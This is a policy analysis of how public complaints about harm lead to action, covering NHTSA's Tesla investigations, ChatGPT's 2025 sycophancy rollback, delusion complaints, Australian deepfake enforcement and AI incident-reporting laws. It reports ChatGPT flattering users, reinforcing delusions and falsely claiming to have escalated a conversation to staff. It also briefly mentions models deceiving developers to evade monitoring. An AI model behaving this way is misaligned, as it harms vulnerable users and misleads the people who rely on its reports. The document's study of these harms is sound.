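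In August the Bureau went further and said it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints. Berry's *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026) reports that the Bureau considered these accounts one-sided. The Bureau also dropped its online charts of the data. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that consumer advocates warned the public would find it harder to see patterns of misconduct.

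A complaint gives only one side, as the Bureau says, but publishing the company's answer beside it would have dealt with this without hiding the complaint. Jacobs (2026) points out in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* that journalists had used the accounts in several investigations. Some people in the industry valued them too, and Tal (2026) argues in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake* that financial companies have lost a vital source of business intelligence.

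Losing the published text matters for AI as well. A borrower's own description of an unexplained refusal might be the first sign that a lender's new model has a fault, and no category on the complaint form would reveal that fault. The estimate of how many of these complaints were written with AI's help also relied on that text, and outsiders can't repeat it for new complaints unless the Bureau gives them access.

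### What newer research on corruption adds

Kukutschka (2016), in *Technology against corruption*, found that most corruption-reporting sites became inactive once the press lost interest, and that nobody had systematically studied whether they worked. A Cambodian version of the Bribespot app collected only 40 reports in a year, although its Facebook advertisements reached more than 130,000 people.

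A newer review by U4, a research centre based in Norway, seems much more positive. *What works in anti-corruption* covers 55 studies from 2021 to 2025 and lists social accountability among the approaches that studies generally find effective. U4 uses the term for ordinary people and civil society groups holding officials to account. Three of the eight studies of social accountability found significant effects, and the other five found effects under certain conditions.

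However, only two of the eight deal directly with people reporting corruption. The rest include a laboratory game, a study of local policy councils in Brazil and an evaluation of outside monitors for public contracts. One of the two is a mathematical model in which a bribe-reporting scheme works only if the government promises not to punish people who report themselves. The other, a literature review, found that citizens report corruption effectively if they care about the problem and expect someone to be punished for it. This fits the earlier finding that people report more when they think a report will make a difference.

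U4's good rating for technology also provides little evidence that citizen reporting works. Seven of the 12 studies in that category found significant effects, but they mostly concern online government services and digital payments. These can reduce bribery without anyone filing a report, by removing the meeting at which an official could ask for money or by leaving a record of each payment.

None of the eight studies of social accountability in U4's review found that it failed. This may be partly because U4 gave priority to well-cited studies and prominent publishers, and disappointing results often attract less attention. The eight studies don't include the Kampala experiment, presumably because it measured rubbish rather than corruption. The review therefore suggests that citizens can help under the right conditions, but it doesn't show that opening a reporting site will reduce corruption.

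### Features that recur where reports led to action

This table ranks the features by how good the evidence is that they help, which is not the same as how much they help.

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The complaint is visible to people whose reaction officials fear | Public complaints in China cut violations far more than private ones | Strong, but from one country |
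| The report names a source and a violation that officials can check | Every complaint in the Chinese experiment did this, and vague reports in Kampala had no detectable effect | Moderate, because neither experiment varied it |
| The report fits a decision that the agency already makes | Interviews with staff in Kampala, and MajiVoice's work orders | Moderate |
| The government runs the platform or works with it | All seven of Peixoto and Fox's high scorers, but Lapor scored low | Weak |
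| Someone follows up the report offline | Six of the seven high scorers, but at most half of the others | Weak |
| Officials ask service users directly | A high score in the Dominican Republic and a medium one in Punjab | Weak |
| The law requires an answer | US companies answer complaints, but relief can remain rare | Weak for anything beyond an answer |
| The platform has many users or publishes its reports | No clear link with response among the 23 platforms | None |

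Public complaints rank first but publishing reports ranks last, because a report can be public without anyone important seeing it. The Chinese volunteers tagged the responsible agency where people its directors feared could see the complaint. A report on a charity's website may not reach such people.

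## What public complaints about AI have led to

Tesla drivers' complaints are easier to trace than most complaints about AI because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes its case files. The files show how many complaints arrived, what other evidence investigators used and what the agency decided. They rarely give Tesla's reasons for changing its software, so readers usually have to infer whether a complaint led to a repair.

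When NHTSA's staff notice a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation. If the evidence is strong enough, they upgrade the evaluation to an engineering analysis, which is required before the agency can pursue a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). A recall of driving software usually means an update over the internet. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla had recalled its Full Self-Driving system twice under pressure from NHTSA, once because the software let cars roll slowly through stop signs and once because it let them break other traffic laws.

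### 1,182 complaints about sudden braking

In late 2021 a growing number of Tesla owners told NHTSA that their cars had braked at highway speed for no visible reason. The agency had 99 complaints by the end of the year and opened a case on 16 February 2022. The opening file, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), counts 354 complaints over nine months and estimates that 416,000 cars could be affected. The closing file, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives 314 for the same date and does not explain the difference.

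Eleven weeks later, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla demanding data, it had received 758 complaints. Publicity probably caused some of this increase. According to the closing file, complaints rose around the time of an earlier recall, the opening of the case and several news stories.

NHTSA sent Tesla a second demand in July 2024. It closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it, without requiring any action. By then it had 1,182 complaints and 25,731 reports from Tesla's own records, covering a fleet of 695,000 cars. None of these reports involved a crash. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds and stayed in its lane, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA judged the danger to be low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

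Without duplicates, the two sets came to 25,900 reports, so drivers had sent fewer than 5 per cent of them directly to the agency. That is close to the share of fraud victims in Anderson's surveys who complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The comparison is loose because the file lists only 3,547 separate vehicles, which suggests that many drivers reported the problem several times.

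In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the braking problem. The number of reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The complaints may have prompted the updates, but Tesla also had its own reports and had probably started work on the February update before NHTSA opened the case. Fading publicity could also explain part of the fall in reports, though probably not a fall to three from such a large fleet.

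### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened a case about Full Self-Driving breaking traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 44 complaints, mostly about cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. It also lists 14 incidents from news stories and from crash reports that companies must file under a 2021 order. The order covers crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact.

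Complaints accounted for three-quarters of the 58 incidents but only 3 of the 14 crashes and 5 of the 23 injuries. They showed that the software was making similar mistakes in many places, including many where nobody had crashed, while the crash reports and news stories showed how serious the consequences could be.

Several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA checked with the state's police and transport authority and concluded that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla then acted to fix the problem there, but the file doesn't describe the change or show whether a complaint, a crash or a call from NHTSA prompted it.

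In December NHTSA, which by then had 62 complaints, demanded Tesla's data. Its questions covered railway crossings as well as traffic lights, so the answers should include cases like the Ohio driver's. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 but asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives the reason: a keyword search of Tesla's records had returned many irrelevant items, and staff still had 8,313 to read, at about 300 a day. A further memo, NHTSA's extension of 20 March 2026, moved the last deadline to 17 April, more than six months after the case opened. The public file contains no later decision to upgrade or close the case.

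### Nine crashes and no complaints

A third Tesla case began with four compulsory crash reports and no complaints from drivers. In response, NHTSA opened an evaluation of Full Self-Driving in fog, dust and sun glare in October 2024. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis 17 months later, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the concern that the software might not warn drivers in time when the cameras could no longer detect the road.

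Drivers in these crashes may have blamed the glare or themselves, or assumed the police report was enough. Whatever the reason, an agency that relied on complaints would have missed the problem.

| | Sudden braking | Traffic violations | Poor visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver complaints | 1,182 | 62 | 0 |
| Crashes identified | 0 | 14 | 9 |
| Vehicles when opened | 416,000 | 2.9 million | 2.4 million |
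| Case opened | February 2022 | October 2025 | October 2024 |
| Latest known stage | Closed in June 2026 without action | Tesla's data due by April 2026 | Upgraded in March 2026, with a new data demand in July |

NHTSA didn't rank these three cases by the number of complaints. It closed the one with the most complaints and upgraded the one with none, and its stated reasons for both decisions concerned the danger on the road. Complaints still mattered, because they led NHTSA to open the braking case. Three cases are too few to establish a rule.

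Tesla's response to the fatal crash suggests that a formal report can matter even when the company already has the facts. The crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla submitted its compulsory report on 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the system for detecting poor visibility. NHTSA gives both dates but doesn't say that the report caused the update. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

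### What NHTSA has that an AI database lacks

Every car has a unique identification number, so NHTSA can match a driver's complaint with the manufacturer's record of the same car. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline must show whether the driving software was on, what it detected, what warnings it gave and what the driver did. These details can establish whether the software or the driver ran a red light, which a news article often can't.

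NHTSA also knows roughly how many vehicles could have the fault, and it asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with Full Self-Driving on and off. With those figures, it can calculate violations per mile and see whether a new software version has raised or lowered the rate. Editors of the AI Incident Database usually have no comparable figures for how much an AI system is used. They also can't seek a recall or make a company answer questions.

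These powers have limits. Tesla searches its own records, and in the poor-visibility case it told NHTSA that problems with its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office also points out that Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communications equipment, so the worst crashes are among the easiest to miss.

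The public sees much less than NHTSA does. In *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026), the news site Electrek reports that Tesla filed 236 driver-assistance crash reports for July 2026, up from 135 for March. Four of the July crashes were fatal. In all four reports, Tesla had blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. Without the miles driven, the rise in reports can't show whether the software had become more dangerous.

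Besides filing a complaint, anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a defect. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, notes that the agency then has 120 days to grant or refuse the request. Ordinary complaints have no such deadline. In September 2026 someone sent NHTSA a petition with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed past schools. The agency opened a file on the petition 16 days later, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), with no crash or injury on record. It must grant or refuse the petition by about 21 January 2027.

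### ChatGPT's flattery and the quick rollback

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of extreme flattery. Dai and colleagues describe posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after its release according to Dai and colleagues, or four days after according to OpenAI, which dates the release to 25 April.

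OpenAI said in that account, published on 2 May, that it had monitored user feedback and other signals in the days after the release. The role of users' reactions is therefore well documented, but how much the public posts mattered compared with OpenAI's own data can only be inferred. Some of its testers had also felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its formal tests and a small user trial looked good.

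The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had probably made the flattery worse. OpenAI had started using these ratings as an extra signal in training, and said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Such ratings are also a poor way to detect flattery, because people often like being flattered.

Many of the posts were jokes or deliberate provocations. Dai and colleagues mention monologues by unpleasant fictional characters and dangerous answers that users had deliberately sought. These posts were weak evidence that ChatGPT had harmed anyone but good evidence of a fault, because anyone could type a similar question and see the flattery within a minute.

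### Complaints about delusions

Reports of ChatGPT reinforcing delusions had begun before the April update. On 13 March 2025 a mother in Utah told the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. The magazine WIRED obtained her complaint through a public-records request, as one of 200 that mentioned ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about matters such as cancelling a subscription, but seven people alleged delusions, paranoia or similar crises.

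The Commission could learn little about the size of the problem from only seven complaints. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, or about 560,000 of 800 million people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't show how often the chatbot made matters worse.

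Some people had tried to tell OpenAI first. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. When he realised this was false, ChatGPT told him it had passed the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and at first got automated replies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the transcript and found that ChatGPT had no way of passing it to staff. He also checked part of the transcript with tools that OpenAI had helped develop and had already published. They flagged more than 85 per cent of the ChatGPT messages he checked for unwavering agreement with Brooks. A company that routinely used such tools could have found the conversation without a complaint.

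Brooks later helped the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson started in Quebec in 2025 after someone close to him had a breakdown involving a chatbot. The group collects accounts of such breakdowns and puts the people who send them in touch with one another. It had nearly 300 accounts by early 2026, far more than the Commission had received, probably because a support group offers help to people who write in. The accounts come from people who already suspect that a chatbot was to blame, so they can't show how common such breakdowns are.

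Official action followed, but most of it has no documented link to these complaints:

| Date | Action | Link to complaints about delusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI, to provide information about companion chatbots | None documented, and the orders focused on children and teenagers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI says it has retrained ChatGPT, with advice from clinicians, to respond better to signs of psychosis and mania | Likely influence from publicity and lawsuits, but not documented |
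| November 2025 | Seven lawsuits in California accuse OpenAI of causing suicides or delusions | Direct, because Brooks and other people who say they were harmed are among those suing |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general ask 13 companies to track and fix "sycophantic and delusional outputs" | Probable, since the letter responds to publicised cases |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Not documented, as OpenAI's stated reason was that few people still used it |

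None of these steps was a regulator's order to change ChatGPT. The lawsuits may eventually reveal the most, because a court can make OpenAI hand over logs and internal messages. Getting these records takes far longer than a rollback, and a settlement can end the case before the public sees any of them. Character.AI and Google's settlement concerned teenagers, so it doesn't show how a claim about an adult's delusions would fare.

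### Did going viral make the difference?

Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI noticed the flattery because enough people posted about it. Social media did informally what an aggregated reporting system would do deliberately. They say, however, that this works only for faults that make engaging posts. Flattery was funny and affected almost everyone, but posts about a less entertaining fault that harms a small group may never spread.

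The early complaints about delusions fit this explanation. They were private, each family knew only its own case, and nobody connected them publicly for months. But lack of publicity is a less convincing explanation for the second half of 2025, when "AI psychosis" was a familiar phrase in the press and action was still slower than it had been in April.

The flattery was also much easier to check and to undo. It began with a particular update, anyone could reproduce it, and OpenAI still had the previous version. Delusions develop over weeks of conversation, which an investigator can't easily repeat, and a person's illness or isolation may contribute. The complaint from Utah came before the April update, so OpenAI had no earlier version without the problem to restore. Lawyers may also have made the company more careful about admitting fault. With only two cases, we can't separate these causes,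 but I expect viral complaints to bring fast action mainly when the problem is easy to fix.

When complaints about GPT-5 surged in August 2025, OpenAI again switched versions quickly, giving paying users GPT-4o back within days. But this time the switch restored the model that plaintiffs in the November lawsuits blame for several deaths and breakdowns. Viral complaints show what many users want changed, which is sometimes the opposite of what would protect the few whom the product harms.

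### Sexual images and Australia's eSafety Commissioner

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, takes reports directly from people when someone posts intimate images of them without consent. The Online Safety Act 2021 covers altered images as well as real ones, so victims don't have to prove that AI made the picture, which is one of the hardest steps in reporting AI harm.

eSafety can order a platform, a hosting company or the person who posted an image to remove it, normally within 24 hours. If they refuse, it can ask a court to fine them. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of prominent Australian women. He had ignored a removal notice, and the case had taken about two years. The link between report and outcome is unusually clear here, because the law lets the regulator act on a single image and doesn't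 require it to find a pattern first.

Reports can also point to the tools used to make the images. In June 2025 eSafety said that reports about altered intimate images of under-18s in the previous 18 months had more than doubled the total for the seven years before. That September it formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Australian schoolchildren had been among the victims. The company faced fines of up to A$49.5 million under separate industry rules on child sexual abuse material. By late November it had blocked Australian users, though people elsewhere could still use the services. Given the timing, the warning very likely caused the block.

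eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, can order the removal of material only if it meets a legal definition. In January 2026 it said it had received a small but growing number of reports about sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X. The images of children it had assessed so far did not meet the legal threshold for child sexual exploitation material, so it issued no removal notices for them. X restricted Grok's image editing later that month, but regulators in several countries were already pressing it by then, and nobody can say how much the Australian reports contributed.

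### How often anyone responds

Two studies have looked for responses across whole databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database. Only 48 incidents, or 5 per cent, had a public response from a company or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. To count, a response had to acknowledge the incident directly, but it didn't have to include an apology or a repair.

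Knowing who was responsible for an incident didn't seem to make a formal response more likely. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few formal responses or none. The strongest demands for action and new laws followed incidents with no known maker or user of the AI, mostly deepfakes. This is probably because legislators can respond to a deepfake even when nobody can find the person who made it, while a company can often wait for a news story to pass.

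Richards and colleagues found that organisations tended to get more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. They call this evidence tentative, and it rests on only 48 incidents split between many kinds of victim. The database's editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the 5 per cent figure understates how often companies responded to older incidents. Among incidents added since then, the figure was 5.8 per cent.

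In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found responses far more often. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to identify the actions each article described. They could classify the actions in 6,893 entries, or 71 per cent.

The two figures are so far apart mainly because the studies counted different things. Richards and colleagues wanted a public acknowledgement from whoever was allegedly responsible. Popchanovska and colleagues counted actions by anyone, including lawsuits, official investigations, advice to users and even a company's denial. They started with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk and had to add four categories to it:

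- correcting or restricting a system
- legal and regulatory action
- financial measures
- avoidance and denial

Across the three databases, these additions account for about 40 per cent of nearly 24,000 labels. Lists of recommended safety measures therefore leave out much of what happens after an AI failure. The researchers didn't check whether anyone carried out the actions or whether they worked, so the labels don't show that anything improved. A company that promised a review and never held one would count the same as one that did. The 9,705 entries include events that appear in more than one database.

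### Repairs that never make the news

Both studies depend on the press, which is much more likely to cover a shocking failure than the software update that fixes it. Companies also have little reason to publicise a repair, since an announcement may draw attention to the fault. Using one article per entry makes repairs even easier to miss, because an article written the day after an incident can't describe a repair made three months later.

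Tesla's change at the Joppa junction is public knowledge only because NHTSA mentioned it in a single sentence. Anyone relying on news stories about the crashes there could easily have concluded that the company did nothing. A chatbot company can change its model's behaviour overnight without telling anyone, and most of these changes have no public case file.

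## What AI law requires when the public reports harm

NHTSA can publish case files on Tesla because US law lets it demand carmakers' records and require companies to report crashes. AI laws now impose reporting duties too, mostly on companies, but their definitions of a reportable event leave out most of the harm that ordinary people suffer.

Suppose a woman applies for a housing benefit. The agency's software confuses her with someone of the same name who earns more, so the agency rejects her application and she falls behind on the rent. Nobody has died, and the software may be quite simple.

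### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that decides who gets public benefits. The provider, usually the company that made the system, must report serious incidents to the national market-surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. Sidhu and colleagues quote the Act's definition, under which an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of these:

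- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The company has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other reportable incident. It doesn't have to report near misses.

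The woman's refusal probably doesn't count either. It might if the software made this mistake mainly about people with foreign names, because that could be unlawful discrimination, but she can't see anyone else's case. The provider, the company that wrote the software, also has to find out about the mistake, and it may never do so if she complains and the agency quietly corrects her record.

For now the question is mostly theoretical. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to delay its high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for benefits software and other systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk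 rules, so a lawyer could argue that it took effect in August 2026 as first planned. But it covers only high-risk systems, so companies are unlikely to file many reports under it before the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

A narrower duty is already in force. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this duty doesn't extend to organisations that use the models. If the benefits agency had built its software on one of them, it still wouldn't have to report the harm under Article 55.

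### Complaining to a European regulator

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the market-surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to an investigation. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, obligations that the amendments didn't address keep their original dates. On that reading, people have been able to use Article 85 since 2 August 2026.

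Article 85 may not help the woman, because it covers breaches of the Act and a harm is not always a breach. From December 2027, benefits software will have to be accurate and have a person in charge of overseeing it, and the agency will have to tell applicants about it. Until then, the software can harm her without anyone breaking those rules. She may not even know that software was involved. She can appeal against the refusal in the ordinary way, but nobody handling the appeal has to record it as a case of AI harm.

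A schoolgirl whose classmates used a "nudify" app on her is in a much better position. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The explanatory part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that these safeguards should correct "observed or reported misuse". Her report could therefore help establish that the provider had to act.

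A complaint to a national authority may also have to go to the AI Office, which has exclusive power over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These should include many popular chatbots. A national authority that wants action against one of these systems has to ask the AI Office, which then has up to four months to tell the authority whether it will use its powers. The AI Office doesn't have to give that answer to the person who complained.

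Employees have stronger rights. Under Article 87, the EU's whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act that they learn of through their work. If a caseworker noticed that the software kept confusing people with the same name and reported a suspected breach, retaliation would be illegal. The authority would normally have to acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but the woman who lost her benefit can't rely on those deadlines.

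### California accepts public reports about four kinds of event

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models with the most computing power. They must report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
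- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

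The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 53 also requires the Office to give members of the public a way to report. Each report must include the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The woman's case plainly doesn't qualify. A case in which a chatbot encouraged one person to commit suicide probably wouldn't either, unless the Office accepted an argument that the developer had lost control of the chatbot.

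Even a public report that qualifies may go unread. The law requires the Office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public. All these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the Office must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary won't include unreviewed public reports, and it doesn't have to state how many people used the channel.

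SB 53 limits reporting to a closed list of harms, which is odd given the advice California received. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four benefits of reporting systems, the first being that regulators can discover new kinds of harm without having to specify them in advance. The closed list does keep the workload small, but the same report suggests doing that by asking for less paperwork when the harm is less severe.

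New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version would have covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. Under the terms the governor announced in December 2025, developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This law would not cover the woman's case, for the same reason as in California, whatever channel New York offers the public.

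### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Who receives it | Reply or investigation | What is published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems must | Serious incidents | National authority | The provider must investigate, and the authority must act within seven days | No duty to publish reports |
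| EU Article 55 (in force) | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must | Serious incidents | AI Office | The company must report possible remedies | No duty to publish reports |
| EU Article 85 (in force on Steptoe's reading) | Anyone may | A suspected breach of the AI Act | National authority | The authority must take it into account | No duty to publish complaints |
| EU Article 87 (in force on Steptoe's reading) | People who learn of a breach through work may | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Employer or authority | Feedback, normally within three months | The reporter's identity stays confidential |
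| California SB 53, companies | Frontier developers must | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | The Office must review it | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| California SB 53, public | Anyone may | The same four kinds | Office of Emergency Services | The Office may review it | The same summary, if the Office reviewed the report |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers must | California's definition | Department of Financial Services | No duty to reply to victims | No duty to publish reports |
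| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Users may | Problems with a generative AI service | The company | The company must deal with the complaint and report the result to the user | The company's complaint procedure and time limits |

China's 2023 AI rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to take complaints from users. Mengesha and colleagues overlook these rules when they say that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required reporting of AI incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compared government initiatives around the world and found that only China's dealt with reports from the public.

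China's rules come closest to guaranteeing people an answer to their complaints, but the answer comes from the company the complaint is about. The rules also wouldn't help the woman, because they cover generative AI services and the software that checks her income isn't one.

### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI harm. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, asked Congress to set up a voluntary national reporting hub. The Future Society, a non-profit, proposes requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, while keeping reports of near misses voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would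 define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "misuse" and start with voluntary reports.

Dixon and Frase's plan would do the most for the public. They want compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from professionals and organisations, and an easy way for everyone else to report harm, all using the same basic categories. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. The woman could file a report, and if hundreds of others described the same mistake, an investigator could look for the cause.

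Dixon and Frase's main evidence for compulsory reporting comes from New York's hospitals. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state over a similar period. This ratio of 63 to 1 probably exaggerates the effect of making reporting compulsory, because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. They also credit the compulsory data with helping to reduce operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but with numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

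Better evidence comes from laws that make companies tell state attorneys general about data breaches. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research that found 10.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints of identity theft under these laws, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. Companies are likely to interpret California's four definitions just as literally.

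In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) would start with less compulsory reporting than Dixon and Frase. They recommend compulsory reports only for a short list of severe events, voluntary reports for everything else, and regular reviews of whether to lengthen the list. They argue that broad criteria would overwhelm officials with minor reports. They would also send AI reports to existing agencies where possible, so a report of a fault in an AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration.

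This makes sense for medical devices, where the regulator already has experts and powers. It works less well for the woman, because the agency responsible for housing benefits is the one that refused her. Dixon and Frase also warn that harms from general-purpose AI could fall between regulators, and that a focus on physical harm leaves out discrimination. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a central office to coordinate the agencies, but this would help only if the office could take cases that no agency wanted.

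### Learning from mistakes or punishing them

People disagree about who should report partly because they disagree about what reports are for. Wei and Heim argue that one system can't easily both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will keep quiet. America's Aviation Safety Reporting System therefore sends reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and removes the names. It has received more than two million reports since 1975.

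US railways copied this design with much less success. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt AI companies would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already keep much of their technical information secret.

A confidential system could still get the name-matching fault fixed, which would help the next applicant, but it wouldn't get this applicant her benefit or establish who was responsible. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for fixing faults and for holding people responsible, and a victim's complaint clearly belongs in the second.

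Companies' fear of lawsuits affects incident reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that reports could lead to litigation and that sweeping reporting duties might produce little useful information. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company that learned from reported incidents would have written proof that it had acted reasonably. That is true if the company fixed the fault, but if it knew about the fault and did nothing, the same record would help the people suing it.

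McGregor thinks this problem is serious enough that governments should start with reports of AI security incidents, such as an attacker tricking an AI system into leaking data, and build up staff and experience before moving on to other harms. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies mostly accept this because the information helps them too. Powerful companies will fight the collection of harm reports because it makes them easier to sue.

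McGregor is probably right about the politics, but this plan would leave the woman waiting for years, because nobody attacked the software that refused her. Experience from security may also not apply well to safety, because security teams often keep a weakness secret until they have fixed it, while Wei and Heim stress that learning about safety depends on sharing information. McGregor accepts that the two fields work differently and wants governments to label security data so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

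The OECD has instead worked on what reports contain. Its 2025 common framework has 29 criteria, covering matters such as the type of harm, the people affected, and the system's task and data. Countries that used the same criteria could combine their reports. But the framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, and the woman could answer only the questions about what happened to her.

The organisations that built and ran the system have to provide the technical answers. For AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep the activity logs and the system's written reasoning, and give both to investigators on request.

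### What a broad public channel would cost

A channel that accepted any report of AI harm would get many that were trivial, mistaken or about something else. Suppose it received 100,000 reports a year and a reviewer spent half an hour on each. The work would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff, who would cost $4.5 million a year at $150,000 each, including overheads. Gailmard and colleagues note that the budget of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main technical body for AI, was $10 million in 2024.

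Accepting every report doesn't require investigating every one. Reviewers could read a random sample of 2,000, which would take 1,000 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. If 5 per cent of all reports were about benefits, the sample would usually put the figure between 4 and 6 per cent. But the sample could easily miss rare problems. If only ten of the 100,000 reports described the same dangerous fault, the sample would have an 82 per cent chance of containing none of them. The form would therefore also have to ask whether anyone had died or been seriously hurt, and staff would have to read every report where the answer was yes.

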